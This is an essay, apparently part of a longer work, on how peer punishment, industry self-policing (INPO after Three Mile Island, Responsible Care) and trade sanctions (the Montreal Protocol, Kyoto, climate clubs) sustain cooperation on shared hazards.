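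John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published the best-known demonstration of the problem in 1990. Players repeatedly chose one of seven levels of effort, and the lowest choice in the group determined what everyone received. Any level was an equilibrium if everyone chose it, and the highest was best for all. According to *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (Fatas and Mateu, 2015), groups hardly ever settled on the highest level in almost every version of the game. Later experimenters had more success when they let players communicate, made groups compete or had players move in sequence.

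Group size helps explain the difficulty. Suppose that a player can keep 50 units or contribute them, and that contributing pays 100 if everyone else contributes and nothing otherwise. Contributing is worthwhile only if the chance that all the others will contribute exceeds one half. In a group of four, that means each of the other three must be at least 79 per cent likely to contribute, and in a group of ten the figure rises to 93 per cent for each of the other nine. A player may therefore hold back even while trusting every other member fairly well.

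Fatas and Mateu tested whether peer punishment could overcome this problem. They ran the experiment in Valencia because earlier experiments in southern Europe had found a lot of antisocial punishment, in which players punish contributors. Sixty students played a linear public goods game in fixed groups of four, with 50 units each per round and a marginal per capita return of 0.5. Another 56 played a game in which each member received twice the group's smallest contribution. The two games paid the same if all four members gave the same amount. Every group played 20 rounds without punishment and then 20 with it. Each punishment point cost the punisher 2 units and the target 6, and players did not learn who had punished them.

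| | Linear game | Weakest-link game |
|---|---|---|
| **Public good provided without punishment, as a share of the maximum** | 41% | 53% |
| **Public good provided with punishment** | 60% | 83% |
| **How often players punished someone who had given less than they had** | 48% | 34% |
| **How often players punished someone who had given more** | 33% | 8% |
| **Share of the possible gains that groups earned without punishment** | 41% | 46% |
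| **Share of the possible gains that groups earned with punishment** | 18% | 69% |

Punishment increased the public good in both games, but in the linear game its costs exceeded the benefit. Eleven of the 15 linear groups earned less with punishment, while 11 of the 14 weakest-link groups earned more. Punishment of low contributors did not differ significantly between the two games, but antisocial punishment was much rarer in the weakest-link groups.

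The payoffs suggest why. Suppose three players give 50 units and the fourth gives 20. In the linear game, the fourth earns 115 and the others 85. If punishment persuades the fourth to give 50, everyone earns 100, so the others gain 15 each and the fourth loses 15. In the weakest-link game, the fourth earns 70 and the others only 40. If the fourth gives 50, everyone again earns 100, so the others gain 60 each and the fourth gains 30. Punished players may want revenge in the linear game because they are forced to give up an advantage, whereas in the weakest-link game punishment pushes them towards a choice that also benefits them.

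Punishment is also less likely to be needed for long in the weakest-link game than in the linear game. A low contributor in the linear game has a reason to free ride again as soon as the threat of punishment disappears. In the weakest-link game, the low contributor may have expected the others to give little, and once everyone expects full contributions, nobody gains by giving less. Fatas and Mateu found that low contributors raised their contributions by more in the weakest-link groups. High contributors cut theirs in the linear groups but not in the weakest-link groups, even though giving more than the minimum earned them nothing there. The lowest contributor in a weakest-link group is also an obvious target for punishment, because that player determines everyone's earnings.

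Fatas and Mateu do not claim to have proved what caused the difference. Punishment always came in the second half of the experiment, so some of the improvement may come from practice or the fresh start. But both games had the same order, and the two sets of groups provided almost the same amount of the public good in the first round with punishment, with the gap opening only afterwards. The study covered one city and groups of four. Players saw every contribution exactly, so they always knew who the weakest member was, whereas a virus or a contaminated shipment can pass through several firms before anyone notices it.

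All the students could also afford to contribute more, but in an industry the weakest member may be a small firm that lacks the money or skilled staff to meet the others' standard. Punishing such a firm will not make it safer, and a fine leaves it with less to spend on safety. The other members may do better to pay for its improvements or to stop accepting its bags.

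## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island: firms that police one another

American power companies that run nuclear reactors inspect one another's plants, grade them and lend staff to those that do badly. They began this after part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, mechanical faults started the accident and human errors made it much worse. The commission told the industry to police its own standards of excellence, in addition to obeying stricter government rules. Economists use the term industry self-regulation for firms in the same business setting standards for one another.

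### Why the worst operator mattered to the rest

Before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, each nuclear utility largely kept to itself. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which draws on more than a hundred interviews, describes how the accident made utilities realise that the public and the government would judge all of them by the least safe. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied the nuclear industry in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies, notes that the reaction to the accident kept nuclear power from expanding in the United States for more than three decades. Utilities that had nothing to do with the accident also lost their chance to grow.

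An industry's reputation is a public good among its members, and one bad member can do most of the damage to it. Suppose 65 nuclear sites each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident in a year, and a 66th, badly run site has a 1 in 100 chance. The badly run site then accounts for about 60 per cent of the industry's risk, and halving its risk would prevent more accidents than halving the risk at all 65 others.

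A shared reputation gives every utility a reason to care how the others behave, but it doesn't remove the temptation to economise on safety. Suppose better crew training costs a utility $10 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a serious accident at its plant by 0.1 percentage points. An accident would cost that utility $4 billion and each of 25 others $1 billion. The training is worth $4 million a year to the utility that pays for it and $29 million to the industry. If the utility skips the training, it is $6 million a year better off on average, while the others are $25 million worse off.

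Under grim trigger, a discount factor of only 0.24 would be enough to keep every utility training, but carrying out the threat would make every plant more dangerous. Penalizing only the offender is safer. In this example, a penalty above $6 million a year would be enough, provided the other utilities can find out who isn't training.

### Inspections, grades and insurance

The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, two months after the President's Commission made its recommendations. INPO's president answers to a board made up mainly of utility chief executives. The oil spill commission describes how INPO worked in about 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. Each utility paid according to the number of reactors it owned, and the $99 million budget came to a little under $1 million per reactor.

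INPO inspected each site every 24 months with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, and another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest were employees of other utilities who joined for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks analysing data from the plant, two weeks on site and one or two more writing and reviewing its report. On site, it watched crews handle simulated emergencies and, where possible, real start-ups and shutdowns. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want managers to focus on ticking boxes.

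Such inspections take weeks of expert work, but they can reveal a careless plant's faults before it has an accident. A utility could still cheat in the two years between inspections. In the training example, a utility that cut its programme the day after the inspectors left could gain $12 million before they returned, so the penalty would have to exceed that.

After each inspection, INPO graded the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It shared the results only with the utilities' chief executives and site managers. At a nuclear safety conference every November, INPO's president took the 26 chief executives into a private room and read out every site's grade. About 40 per cent of sites received a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent a 3 or a 4. Any chief executive whose site received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner, in front of everyone at the conference, INPO congratulated only the plants with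 a 1. A former chief nuclear officer compared the top grade to winning an Academy Award.

This sanction takes only an hour or so of the other executives' time, whereas the punishers in Fehr and Gächter's experiment paid for every punishment point they assigned. Because INPO's president announces the grades, a chief executive who resents a bad one has no particular colleague to retaliate against. The other executives also have a reason to help a struggling plant. They offer to lend it staff, and INPO coordinates the assistance.

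The grades also affect what a utility pays for insurance. Utilities insure against damage at their own plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the industry jointly owns. The insurer reviews the grades at INPO's office and charges better plants lower premiums. It also requires its customers to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight, and no utility had ever tried the second option. A utility that left INPO would probably lose its coverage, and it can't move its reactors, so it can expect to face the same peers at the November meeting for decades.

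The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), carries out its own inspections and can close a plant. INPO meets the NRC four times a year to discuss trends, and informs it when a plant has serious problems. This gives INPO's members a stronger reason to act on its criticism than embarrassment alone would. It is hard to judge how much stronger from the years in which every member cooperated, so the case of one that did not is more informative.

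### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric ran two reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. Austin (1988), writing to the NRC for the company, enclosed a long complaint from INPO's president, Zack Pate, that lists the warnings the company's executives had received. INPO's inspectors found declining performance in December 1984 and told the two most senior executives. A year later INPO gave the plant a grade of 5, and Pate wrote to the chief executive that its standards were "unacceptably low." In April 1986 INPO sent a team to check on progress, and Pate met the two executives privately after operators had mishandled the rods that control the reactor's power. The grade improved to 4 that autumn.

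The regulator, the NRC, was also unhappy and fined the company $200,000 in June 1986 for a series of operator errors. Its chairman met the company's chief executive in November. On 24 March 1987, the NRC's regional office learned that operators were sleeping on duty in the control room (NRC, *Information Notice No. 87-21*, 1987). Operators had also left the control room area unattended at times, according to Stello's *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (1988). The NRC confirmed the reports and ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March.

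The oil spill commission credits INPO with prompting this order, but Pate's letter does not support that. Philadelphia Electric had hired six engineers from General Electric to make its operators more professional. The engineers complained to management, got nowhere and went to the NRC. Pate had good reason to credit INPO with the shutdown if he could, so his account is more believable. The commission also writes that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown. That may have been true later, but the NRC ordered this shutdown almost 15 months after INPO presented the results of the inspection that led to Peach Bottom's first 5.

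The company resisted its peers even while both reactors were idle. It asked INPO to form a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery, but then sent its recovery plan to the NRC without letting the panel review it properly. The company's own investigation turned up reports of video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and INPO had to argue for permission to read the interviews. In September 1987 the plant received another 5. When the inspectors presented further criticisms the following month, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

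In January 1988 Pate went over his head and wrote to the chairman of a special committee of the company's board, with copies for every director. He also asked the company to pass the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the heads of the NRC. According to the oil spill commission, INPO's criticism of the management was so harsh that several top executives lost their jobs, and other utilities concluded that INPO had real power.

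Peach Bottom's reactors did not restart until May and December 1989, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*. The Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million* reports that the NRC proposed its largest fine ever, $1.25 million, for the company, and fines of $500 to $1,000 for each of 33 operators. The company's total bill was about $250 million, mostly for replacement power and changes to the plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, so the fine was at most half a per cent of the total.

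Private criticism failed for more than two years, although the inspectors had correctly identified the trouble and told the people in charge. Shame works on executives who value their peers' opinion, and these executives apparently did not value it enough. INPO succeeded only after the regulator had closed the plant, by taking its complaints to people who could replace the executives or raise the company's costs.

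### How much the institute improved safety

INPO's president, Jim Ellis, described the industry's record to the oil spill commission in August 2010. As World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports, a typical American reactor produced about 63 per cent of its maximum possible output in the 1980s and about 91 per cent by 2010. The average reactor went from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none, and workers' routine exposure to radiation fell by a factor of six.

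These figures come from INPO, and they overlap, since a reactor that shuts down less often also produces more. They measure reliability and good housekeeping better than the risk of a disaster, because disasters are too rare to count. The United States had roughly 3,000 reactor-years in the three decades after Three Mile Island without another meltdown. If the true chance of a meltdown had been 1 in 1,000 per reactor per year, there would still have been a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in that time. The record is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a risk that most people would consider high.

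It is also unclear how much of the improvement INPO caused. Ordinary economics explains some of it. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells its power for $40 per megawatt-hour, raising its output from 63 to 91 per cent of the maximum brings in about $98 million more a year, roughly a hundred times its INPO dues. A utility would want that money even if it owned the only reactor in the country. Operators also had 30 more years of experience by 2010, and the industry had worked hard to standardise its designs and procedures.

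Government also played a large part. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to protest movements that taught themselves to find faults in individual plants, and to the additional regulation and enforcement that followed the accident. Rees, who describes safety practices before the accident as appalling, gives INPO much more of the credit. These explanations are compatible, because the utilities agreed to inspect one another partly out of fear of regulators and protesters.

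The best evidence for INPO's own contribution is what it did at particular plants. Ellis said that in its first 15 years it persuaded some companies to close plants, or to delay opening them, until they had fixed specific safety problems. By then, about 13,000 people had taken part in its reviews, and many took better methods home. But all the utilities belonged, so there are no non-members to compare them with, as there are in the chemical industry.

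### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. In industry polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade association, adopted Responsible Care, a programme begun in Canada four years earlier, and made it a condition of membership.

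Its members agreed to follow more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. The practices required companies to set goals but let them choose their own, so a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. The programme differed from INPO in nearly every way that matters for cooperation.

| Condition for cooperation | INPO, about 2010 | Responsible Care, 1990s |
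|---|---|---|
| **Repeated dealings** | Inspections every two years, annual meeting of chief executives | Frequent meetings and workshops |
| **Visible conduct** | Teams from outside the company grade each plant | Each company assesses itself |
| **Cheap sanctions** | Bad grades in front of peers, higher premiums | Peer pressure, and a power of expulsion that the association never used |
| **Fixed membership** | All nuclear utilities, with insurance at stake | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 companies |
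| **Outside enforcer** | The NRC can close a plant | Nobody outside enforces the programme |

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members nevertheless became cleaner. They matched the annual reports on toxic emissions that American factories must send to the Environmental Protection Agency with data on employee numbers, covering 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit. A plant that emitted more counted as dirty, and a company's score was the average for its plants, weighted by size.

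The companies in the programme in 1990 were dirtier than others of similar size in the same lines of business. They also tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals, which makes sense because such companies have the most to lose from the industry's bad name. Dirty companies had a further reason to join, since membership could make them look no worse than anyone else after an accident or in a lawsuit. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses both this adverse selection problem and free riding.

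From 1990 on, members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members, relative to what was normal for their plants. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period studied. After the programme began, non-members improved faster than before, but members did not. King and Lenox suggest this may be because campaigners and regulators turned their attention to the companies outside the programme.

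The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But that test has little power because it relies only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, or have already made the easiest cuts. The study doesn't cover accidents, which the programme was also meant to prevent. Still, nothing in the data suggests that membership made companies cut their emissions faster.

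This counts against the view that peer pressure is enough. The oil spill commission cites an analysis that attributes Responsible Care's success to executives who press laggards at industry meetings to improve. The executives may well have done this, but they had only the laggards' own reports to go on, and the pressure had no visible effect on members' emissions. An Australian study, Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified collective action problems in the programme. The association could also improve the industry's reputation through public relations without making anything safer, because a polluting company suffers only if people notice, unlike fishermen, who run out of fish if they overfish.

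By 2002, the industry had replaced the programme's old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders verify, according to its representative in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox played a direct role in the programme's reform. He adds that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and that they rely on the threat of regulation or pressure from campaign groups to discipline members. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, so they cannot show whether outside checks made members cleaner. Such checks may achieve little if companies still choose their own targets, because the verifier then confirms only that a target exists.

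### Objections to self-policing

Outsiders cannot check INPO's work because it keeps its grades secret. People who live near a plant graded 4 cannot find out its grade. The usual defence is that staff speak more freely to colleagues than to someone who will publish what they say. This is plausible, and INPO does pass general lessons on to every plant without naming the site where it learned them. But Peach Bottom's managers used confidentiality to avoid outside scrutiny for years. A reasonable compromise is to keep the details private and require the institute to report any plant that repeatedly fails to improve.

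The utilities also pay INPO and sit on its board, which the Union of Concerned Scientists has criticised as a conflict of interest. They have a strong interest in catching a dangerous member, but much less in adopting a costly standard that would protect the public without benefiting any of them. Federal law also limits what they would owe after an accident. Ellis points out that INPO is not allowed to lobby for the industry, which gives it an advantage over a trade association. The American Petroleum Institute, which writes safety standards for oil companies, spent years opposing a federal requirement that they adopt complete safety management systems.

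Self-policing has done badly where the regulator has stepped back. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began letting large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it in 2008, after Bear Stearns and others had failed to see the danger in their mortgage holdings. American power companies also managed their toxic coal ash under a voluntary plan, and in 2008 a dam failed in Tennessee and released more than a billion gallons of it. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation probably needs penalties from well-informed outsiders. INPO's defenders can accept this, since they describe INPO as a supplement to the NRC. The NRC also benefits, because INPO can match industry salaries and hire experts whom a public agency could not afford.

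Antitrust law makes it harder for competitors to punish one another, because they could use the same powers to drive out a rival. The Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* notes that this worries oil executives more than it does regulated utilities. Legislators can solve this problem by allowing firms to cooperate on safety under supervision. The firms can also leave the penalties to a regulator or an insurer and only inspect and grade one another.

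The hardest feature of the nuclear industry to reproduce is how little its members competed. A utility in Pennsylvania lost no customers when one in California learned to run its reactor better, so it could lend its best engineers without helping a rival. Rees's observation that the utilities were isolated from one another before 1979 shows that an industry can become more cohesive after a shock, but it doesn't show that rivals would. In the training example, a penalty of just over $6 million a year was enough. If skipping the training also let a company reach the market sooner and win $50 million of business from the others, the penalty would have to exceed $56 million, and embarrassment at a conference would probably not be a large enough penalty.

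Inspectors visiting a rival technology firm, such as an AI developer, would also see its trade secrets. An institute could avoid this by using only permanent staff, but firms would then lose much of the learning that INPO's visitors bring back to their own companies. Competition and the lack of an outside enforcer are therefore bigger obstacles for such firms than secrecy or antitrust law. A government that controls something the firms need can reduce both of these bigger obstacles. The oil spill commission suggested that the federal government could require oil companies to join a safety institute before they drill on the federal seabed. Firms that need no licence can stay outside such an institute, and Nash notes that companies outside a trade association already enjoy many of the benefits that its members pay for.

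## The Montreal Protocol: trade sanctions between states

No authority can require a state to join a treaty the way a government can require companies to join a safety institute. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) traces this rule to the 1648 Treaty of Westphalia, which established that states are sovereign and legally equal. A treaty on a shared hazard therefore lasts only if its members prefer staying in it to leaving.

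The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals, which manufacturers used in products such as refrigerators and air conditioners. These chemicals destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The OECD notes that they do the same damage wherever they escape. A state that gives them up pays the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone, as in the linear public goods game. Yet every state has joined the treaty, and together they have almost eliminated the chemicals.

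### Why voluntary treaties stay small

A treaty is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, with no higher authority to compel either. Barrett (1994) asks in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* how much such treaties can achieve. In the simplest version of the problem, cutting emissions costs a state 1 and gives 0.3 to every state, including itself. A state that cuts alone loses 0.7. Treaty members decide together, and they cut only if that leaves them better off than if none of them cut.

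Three members would each get 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 by cutting, so they don't cut. Four members each get 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. If one of the four leaves, the other three stop cutting and everyone gets 0, so no member wants to leave. Five members would each get 0.5, but a member that left would get 1.2, because the other four would still gain by cutting and would continue. An outsider has no reason to join a treaty of four, because it already gets 1.2 without cutting. The only self-enforcing treaty that achieves anything therefore has exactly four members.

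With ten states, this treaty produces a total gain of 8, compared with 20 if every state cut. With a hundred states, it still has four members and produces only 4 per cent of the possible gain. Raising the benefit makes the treaty smaller. If each cut gave every state 0.6, cutting would be worthwhile for two members and no third would join, even though full cooperation among ten states would now be worth 5 to each instead of 2. Nordhaus also finds that stable treaties have only two or three members when identical countries choose how deeply to cut.

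Repeating the game may do little to sustain cooperation if states can renegotiate the punishment. By the formula for grim trigger, ten states could all keep cutting with a discount factor as low as 0.26, but this assumes that they would stop cutting if one state left. In fact, the other nine would get 1.7 each by carrying on without it and nothing by stopping, so they would have every reason to meet again and call off the punishment. The state thinking of leaving knows this. Barrett also studies a repeated game that allows only punishments the members would not want to renegotiate, and again finds that treaties can do little.

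### Adding a trade penalty

A separate penalty on outsiders can keep all ten states in the treaty. When all ten are members, each gets 2. If one state leaves, the other nine keep cutting, so the state that left gets 2.7 minus the penalty. Everyone stays if the penalty is above 0.7, the cost of a state's cut minus its own benefit from that cut.

If every outsider faced such a penalty from the start, all ten states would join at once. A trade penalty is weaker at first because it depends on how many states apply it. Suppose that members refuse to trade with outsiders, however few members there are, and that each broken trading relationship lowers each side's payoff by 0.2.

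| Other states already in the treaty | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | −2.5 | 0 |
| **3** | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| **6** | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| **7** | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| **9** | 2.0 | 0.9 |

A state gains by joining only if at least seven others have joined. This is an assurance game with a tipping point, like the one among the airlines. The first states to join would cut themselves off from most of their trading partners and gain little in return.

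A minimum participation clause removes this risk. If the treaty takes effect only once seven states have ratified it, a state that ratifies early loses nothing if too few others follow, and once seven have ratified, the remaining three gain by joining too. Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, finds that a credible threat of trade sanctions, combined with such a clause, may sustain full cooperation. No state loses trade under full cooperation, because there are no outsiders left to sanction.

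The ban's credibility depends on what members expect the outsiders to do. With eight members and two outsiders, the ban lowers each member's payoff by 0.4. The members will accept this loss if they expect the last two to join, but they would rather lift the ban if they thought the outsiders would never join.

### What the ozone treaty requires

The original treaty was fairly modest. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, industrialised countries had to freeze their production and use of the five most common CFCs and then halve them by 2000. Developing countries had ten extra years to meet each obligation and could increase their use in the meantime.

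The treaty had its own minimum participation clause. *Article 16*, as published by the Ozone Secretariat of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), set 1 January 1989 as the starting date, provided that at least eleven members accounting for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption had ratified. Because the clause counted consumption as well as states, a few large users could bring the treaty into force, and it could not take effect without most of them.

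*Article 4* of the Protocol, published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, sets out the trade sanctions. The 1987 version required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Members then had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators with CFCs in their cooling systems, and ban imports of those too. They also agreed not to subsidise exports of CFC-making equipment to non-members. A state outside the treaty could escape the import bans by showing that it met the treaty's limits and reporting its data, so the bans depended on a state's conduct as well as its membership.

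Later amendments banned exports to non-members too. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's amended *Article 4*, a state that has not accepted the limits on a chemical counts as a non-member for trade in that chemical. The sanction can therefore extend to each new substance the members add to the treaty, and a member that ignores the additions risks trade restrictions.

A 1990 amendment added payments from rich members to the Multilateral Fund, which covers developing members' compliance costs. The fund had received nearly $5.1 billion by May 2023. This combination of payments and penalties is unusual because, as Góis and colleagues point out, punishment is very hard to carry out in international agreements.

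According to the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer*, members must also report their production and trade, and they license imports and exports of the chemicals. If a member misses its targets, the others can offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of its rights under the treaty, including trading rights. If a treaty penalised only outsiders, states would have an incentive to join and then cheat.

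The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Facts and figures on ozone protection* reports that the protocol has universal membership, with 198 parties, and that they have phased out 99 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. If the parties continue to comply, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic.

### Whether the sanctions made the difference

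Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that the threat of a trade ban was decisive, though states might have joined without it. When members cut production, factories elsewhere could expand and sell to the members' customers, a problem economists call leakage. The ban prevented this, which gave members a reason to enforce it. As more states joined, outsiders had fewer places to buy and sell. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes this as a tipping point that all but forced the remaining states to join.

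Barrett adds that members never had to impose the restrictions. This is hard to reconcile with the treaty, which required import bans from January 1990, when most states had not yet joined. Some trade with non-members probably did stop, at least formally. Every state has since joined, so the original ban no longer applies to anyone.

The statistical evidence is thin. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, find that trade liberalisation was associated with faster ratification of the treaty's amendments, which is what we would expect if access to trade induced states to ratify. But governments that sign trade deals may simply be more willing to join international agreements of any kind. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why cooperate*, tested whether states' decisions to ratify depended on one another and rejected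 free riding as an explanation. Trade sanctions could account for this result by removing the temptation to free ride, but the temptation may never have been strong.

Some states probably felt little temptation to free-ride. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists several reasons: scientists agreed about the cause, people understood the risk of skin cancer, reasonable substitutes for CFCs were available, and some influential states would have gained by acting alone. UNEP reports US government estimates that the treaty will prevent 2.3 million skin cancer deaths in the United States among people born up to 2100. That figure includes the benefit of other countries' cuts, so it overstates what the United States could have achieved alone, but even a fraction of it might have justified replacing CFCs.

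Producers had less to lose from the treaty than one might expect. Barrett notes that the companies making the old chemicals were also the best placed to develop replacements, and the treaty opened a market for the replacements as it closed the old one. Those companies would have benefited from a ban on a competitor's cheaper CFCs.

James Murdoch and Todd Sandler went further in 1997 and argued that the treaty's first targets required no more than countries were already willing to do for themselves. They found that countries' cuts in CFC emissions before the treaty rose almost linearly with national income, which fits a model in which each country acts alone. Wagner (2009), in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good*, objects that most of their emissions figures were estimates, which overstated the cuts compared with countries' reports to UNEP. Another objection was that the estimation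 method could itself have produced the close link with income. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, reply that governments at the time had only these figures to go on. This helps explain what governments believed about one another, but it is a weaker defence of the figures as a record of what each government did.

Self-interest probably explains well how the treaty began, when rich countries agreed to halve their use of chemicals they could replace. It is a less convincing explanation for the complete phase-out, or for why poorer countries joined when they had more urgent problems than the ozone layer. Those countries faced the trade ban and received money from the fund at almost the same time, so the dates on which they joined cannot show which persuaded them.

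The explanations also support each other. In the example with ten states, a substitute that lowers the cost of cutting from 1 to 0.5 lowers the penalty needed from 0.7 to 0.2. If the cost is below 0.3, no penalty is needed. A mild sanction may have worked for CFCs because giving them up turned out to be cheap, so the same sanction might not make states give up something expensive.

### The Kyoto Protocol

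The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on greenhouse gas emissions, but it had no comparable sanction.

| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must cut** | All members, with more time for poorer ones | Industrialised members only |
| **How long the limits last** | Permanently | 2008 to 2012 |
| **Help for poorer members** | A fund covers their costs | Credits for individual projects |
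| **Penalty for staying out** | Restrictions on trade in the controlled chemicals and products containing them | None |
| **Penalty for breaking the limits** | Possible loss of rights under the treaty | Deeper cuts in the next period |

The United States helped to design the Kyoto Protocol but did not ratify it. Canada ratified it and promised to cut emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but in 2005 its emissions were 30 per cent above that target. Russia joined with a limit far higher than its actual emissions, which had collapsed along with Soviet industry. Membership therefore cost Russia nothing and gave it spare permits to sell.

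The penalty for breaking the limits could not have stopped Canada. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an additional 130 tonnes in the next period. Barrett explains that this threat was empty because the offender had to impose the penalty on itself, and could first demand a generous limit for the next period as a condition of signing up again. Other members could suspend its right to trade permits, but that would have changed the price of permits and hurt some of the countries imposing the suspension.

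Barrett contrasts this with a dispute over steel. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled them illegal. The European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on goods such as Florida citrus, less than a year before a presidential election in which Florida was likely to matter. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. As the injured party, the European Union controlled the penalty and had good reason to impose it.

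CFCs were a small group of chemicals with replacements on the way, whereas cutting carbon dioxide means changing how countries produce most of their energy. Even a well-designed penalty in Kyoto would therefore have had to be much larger. According to a study that Barrett cites, by 2008 the ozone treaty had reduced greenhouse gas emissions by four times as much as Kyoto aimed to, because many chemicals that destroy ozone also warm the climate.

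### A climate club

Nordhaus estimated how large a trade penalty on carbon emissions would have to be. He proposed a club of countries that agree to a minimum domestic carbon price, such as $25 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He modelled the world as 15 regions, each pursuing its own economic interest, and tested four carbon prices with tariffs from 0 to 10 per cent.

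| Minimum carbon price | Cut in emissions if every region joins | What the tariff achieves |
|---|---|---|
| **$12.50** | 9% | Full or nearly full membership at 2 to 3% |
| **$25** | 18% | Full or nearly full membership at 2 to 3% |
| **$50** | 36% | Over 90% of the possible gains at 5% |
| **$100** | 72% | Full membership not reached even at 10% |

No region joined at any carbon price when the tariff was zero. Nordhaus also ran the model without penalties, starting with a group of the countries that had accepted limits under Kyoto, and the group broke up in every simulation.

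He shows how the tariff works with a hypothetical example in which the United States decides whether to join a club that all other rich countries have joined. The club has a carbon price of $25 and a tariff of 4 per cent. The figures are net benefits to the United States in billions of dollars a year.

| | United States joins | United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **No tariff** | −1.2 | 7.0 |
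| **4% tariff** | 35.5 | −8.6 |

Joining costs the United States $8.2 billion a year without a tariff, but brings it a gain of $44.1 billion with one. Most of that gain comes from tariffs on the remaining outsiders' goods and would disappear once everyone had joined. Leaving a complete club would still be a mistake in the model, because even at a tariff of only 2 per cent the United States would lose about $10 billion a year as the only outsider, more than the $8.2 billion it would save. This is the same comparison as that between the penalty and 0.7.

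The tariff fails at $100 because the cost of joining rises steeply with the carbon price, while the cost of the tariff stays the same. At moderate tariffs, so few regions join the $100 club that the global average carbon price is lower than with a $50 target.

Nordhaus assumes that countries have rewritten trade law to allow the tariffs and that outsiders do not retaliate. The second assumption is doubtful. If retaliation only cancelled what the United States earned from its own tariffs, the country would still be $7.4 billion a year better off inside the club than outside it, but heavier retaliation could easily reverse that. Nordhaus calls his results an extended example and warns that the proposal could endanger an open trading system that took decades to negotiate.

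Barrett doubts that countries would carry out a threat on this scale, since more severe punishments tend to be less credible. He also asks who would have the right to decide what a country owes and how to punish it, and thinks that tariffs in support of an unfair agreement might only start a trade war. The costs are uneven even in Nordhaus's model, where regions that use a lot of carbon, such as South Africa, can lose whether they join or not. Bourany (2024) asks how to design a climate agreement that deals with redistribution as well as free riding.

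Sanctions can also fail to achieve their aim. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders*, model two groups of countries that differ in fuel demand and in the damage they suffer. In some cases, an embargo on free riders stabilized an otherwise unstable global treaty. In others, it was unnecessary or ineffective, or even made matters worse.

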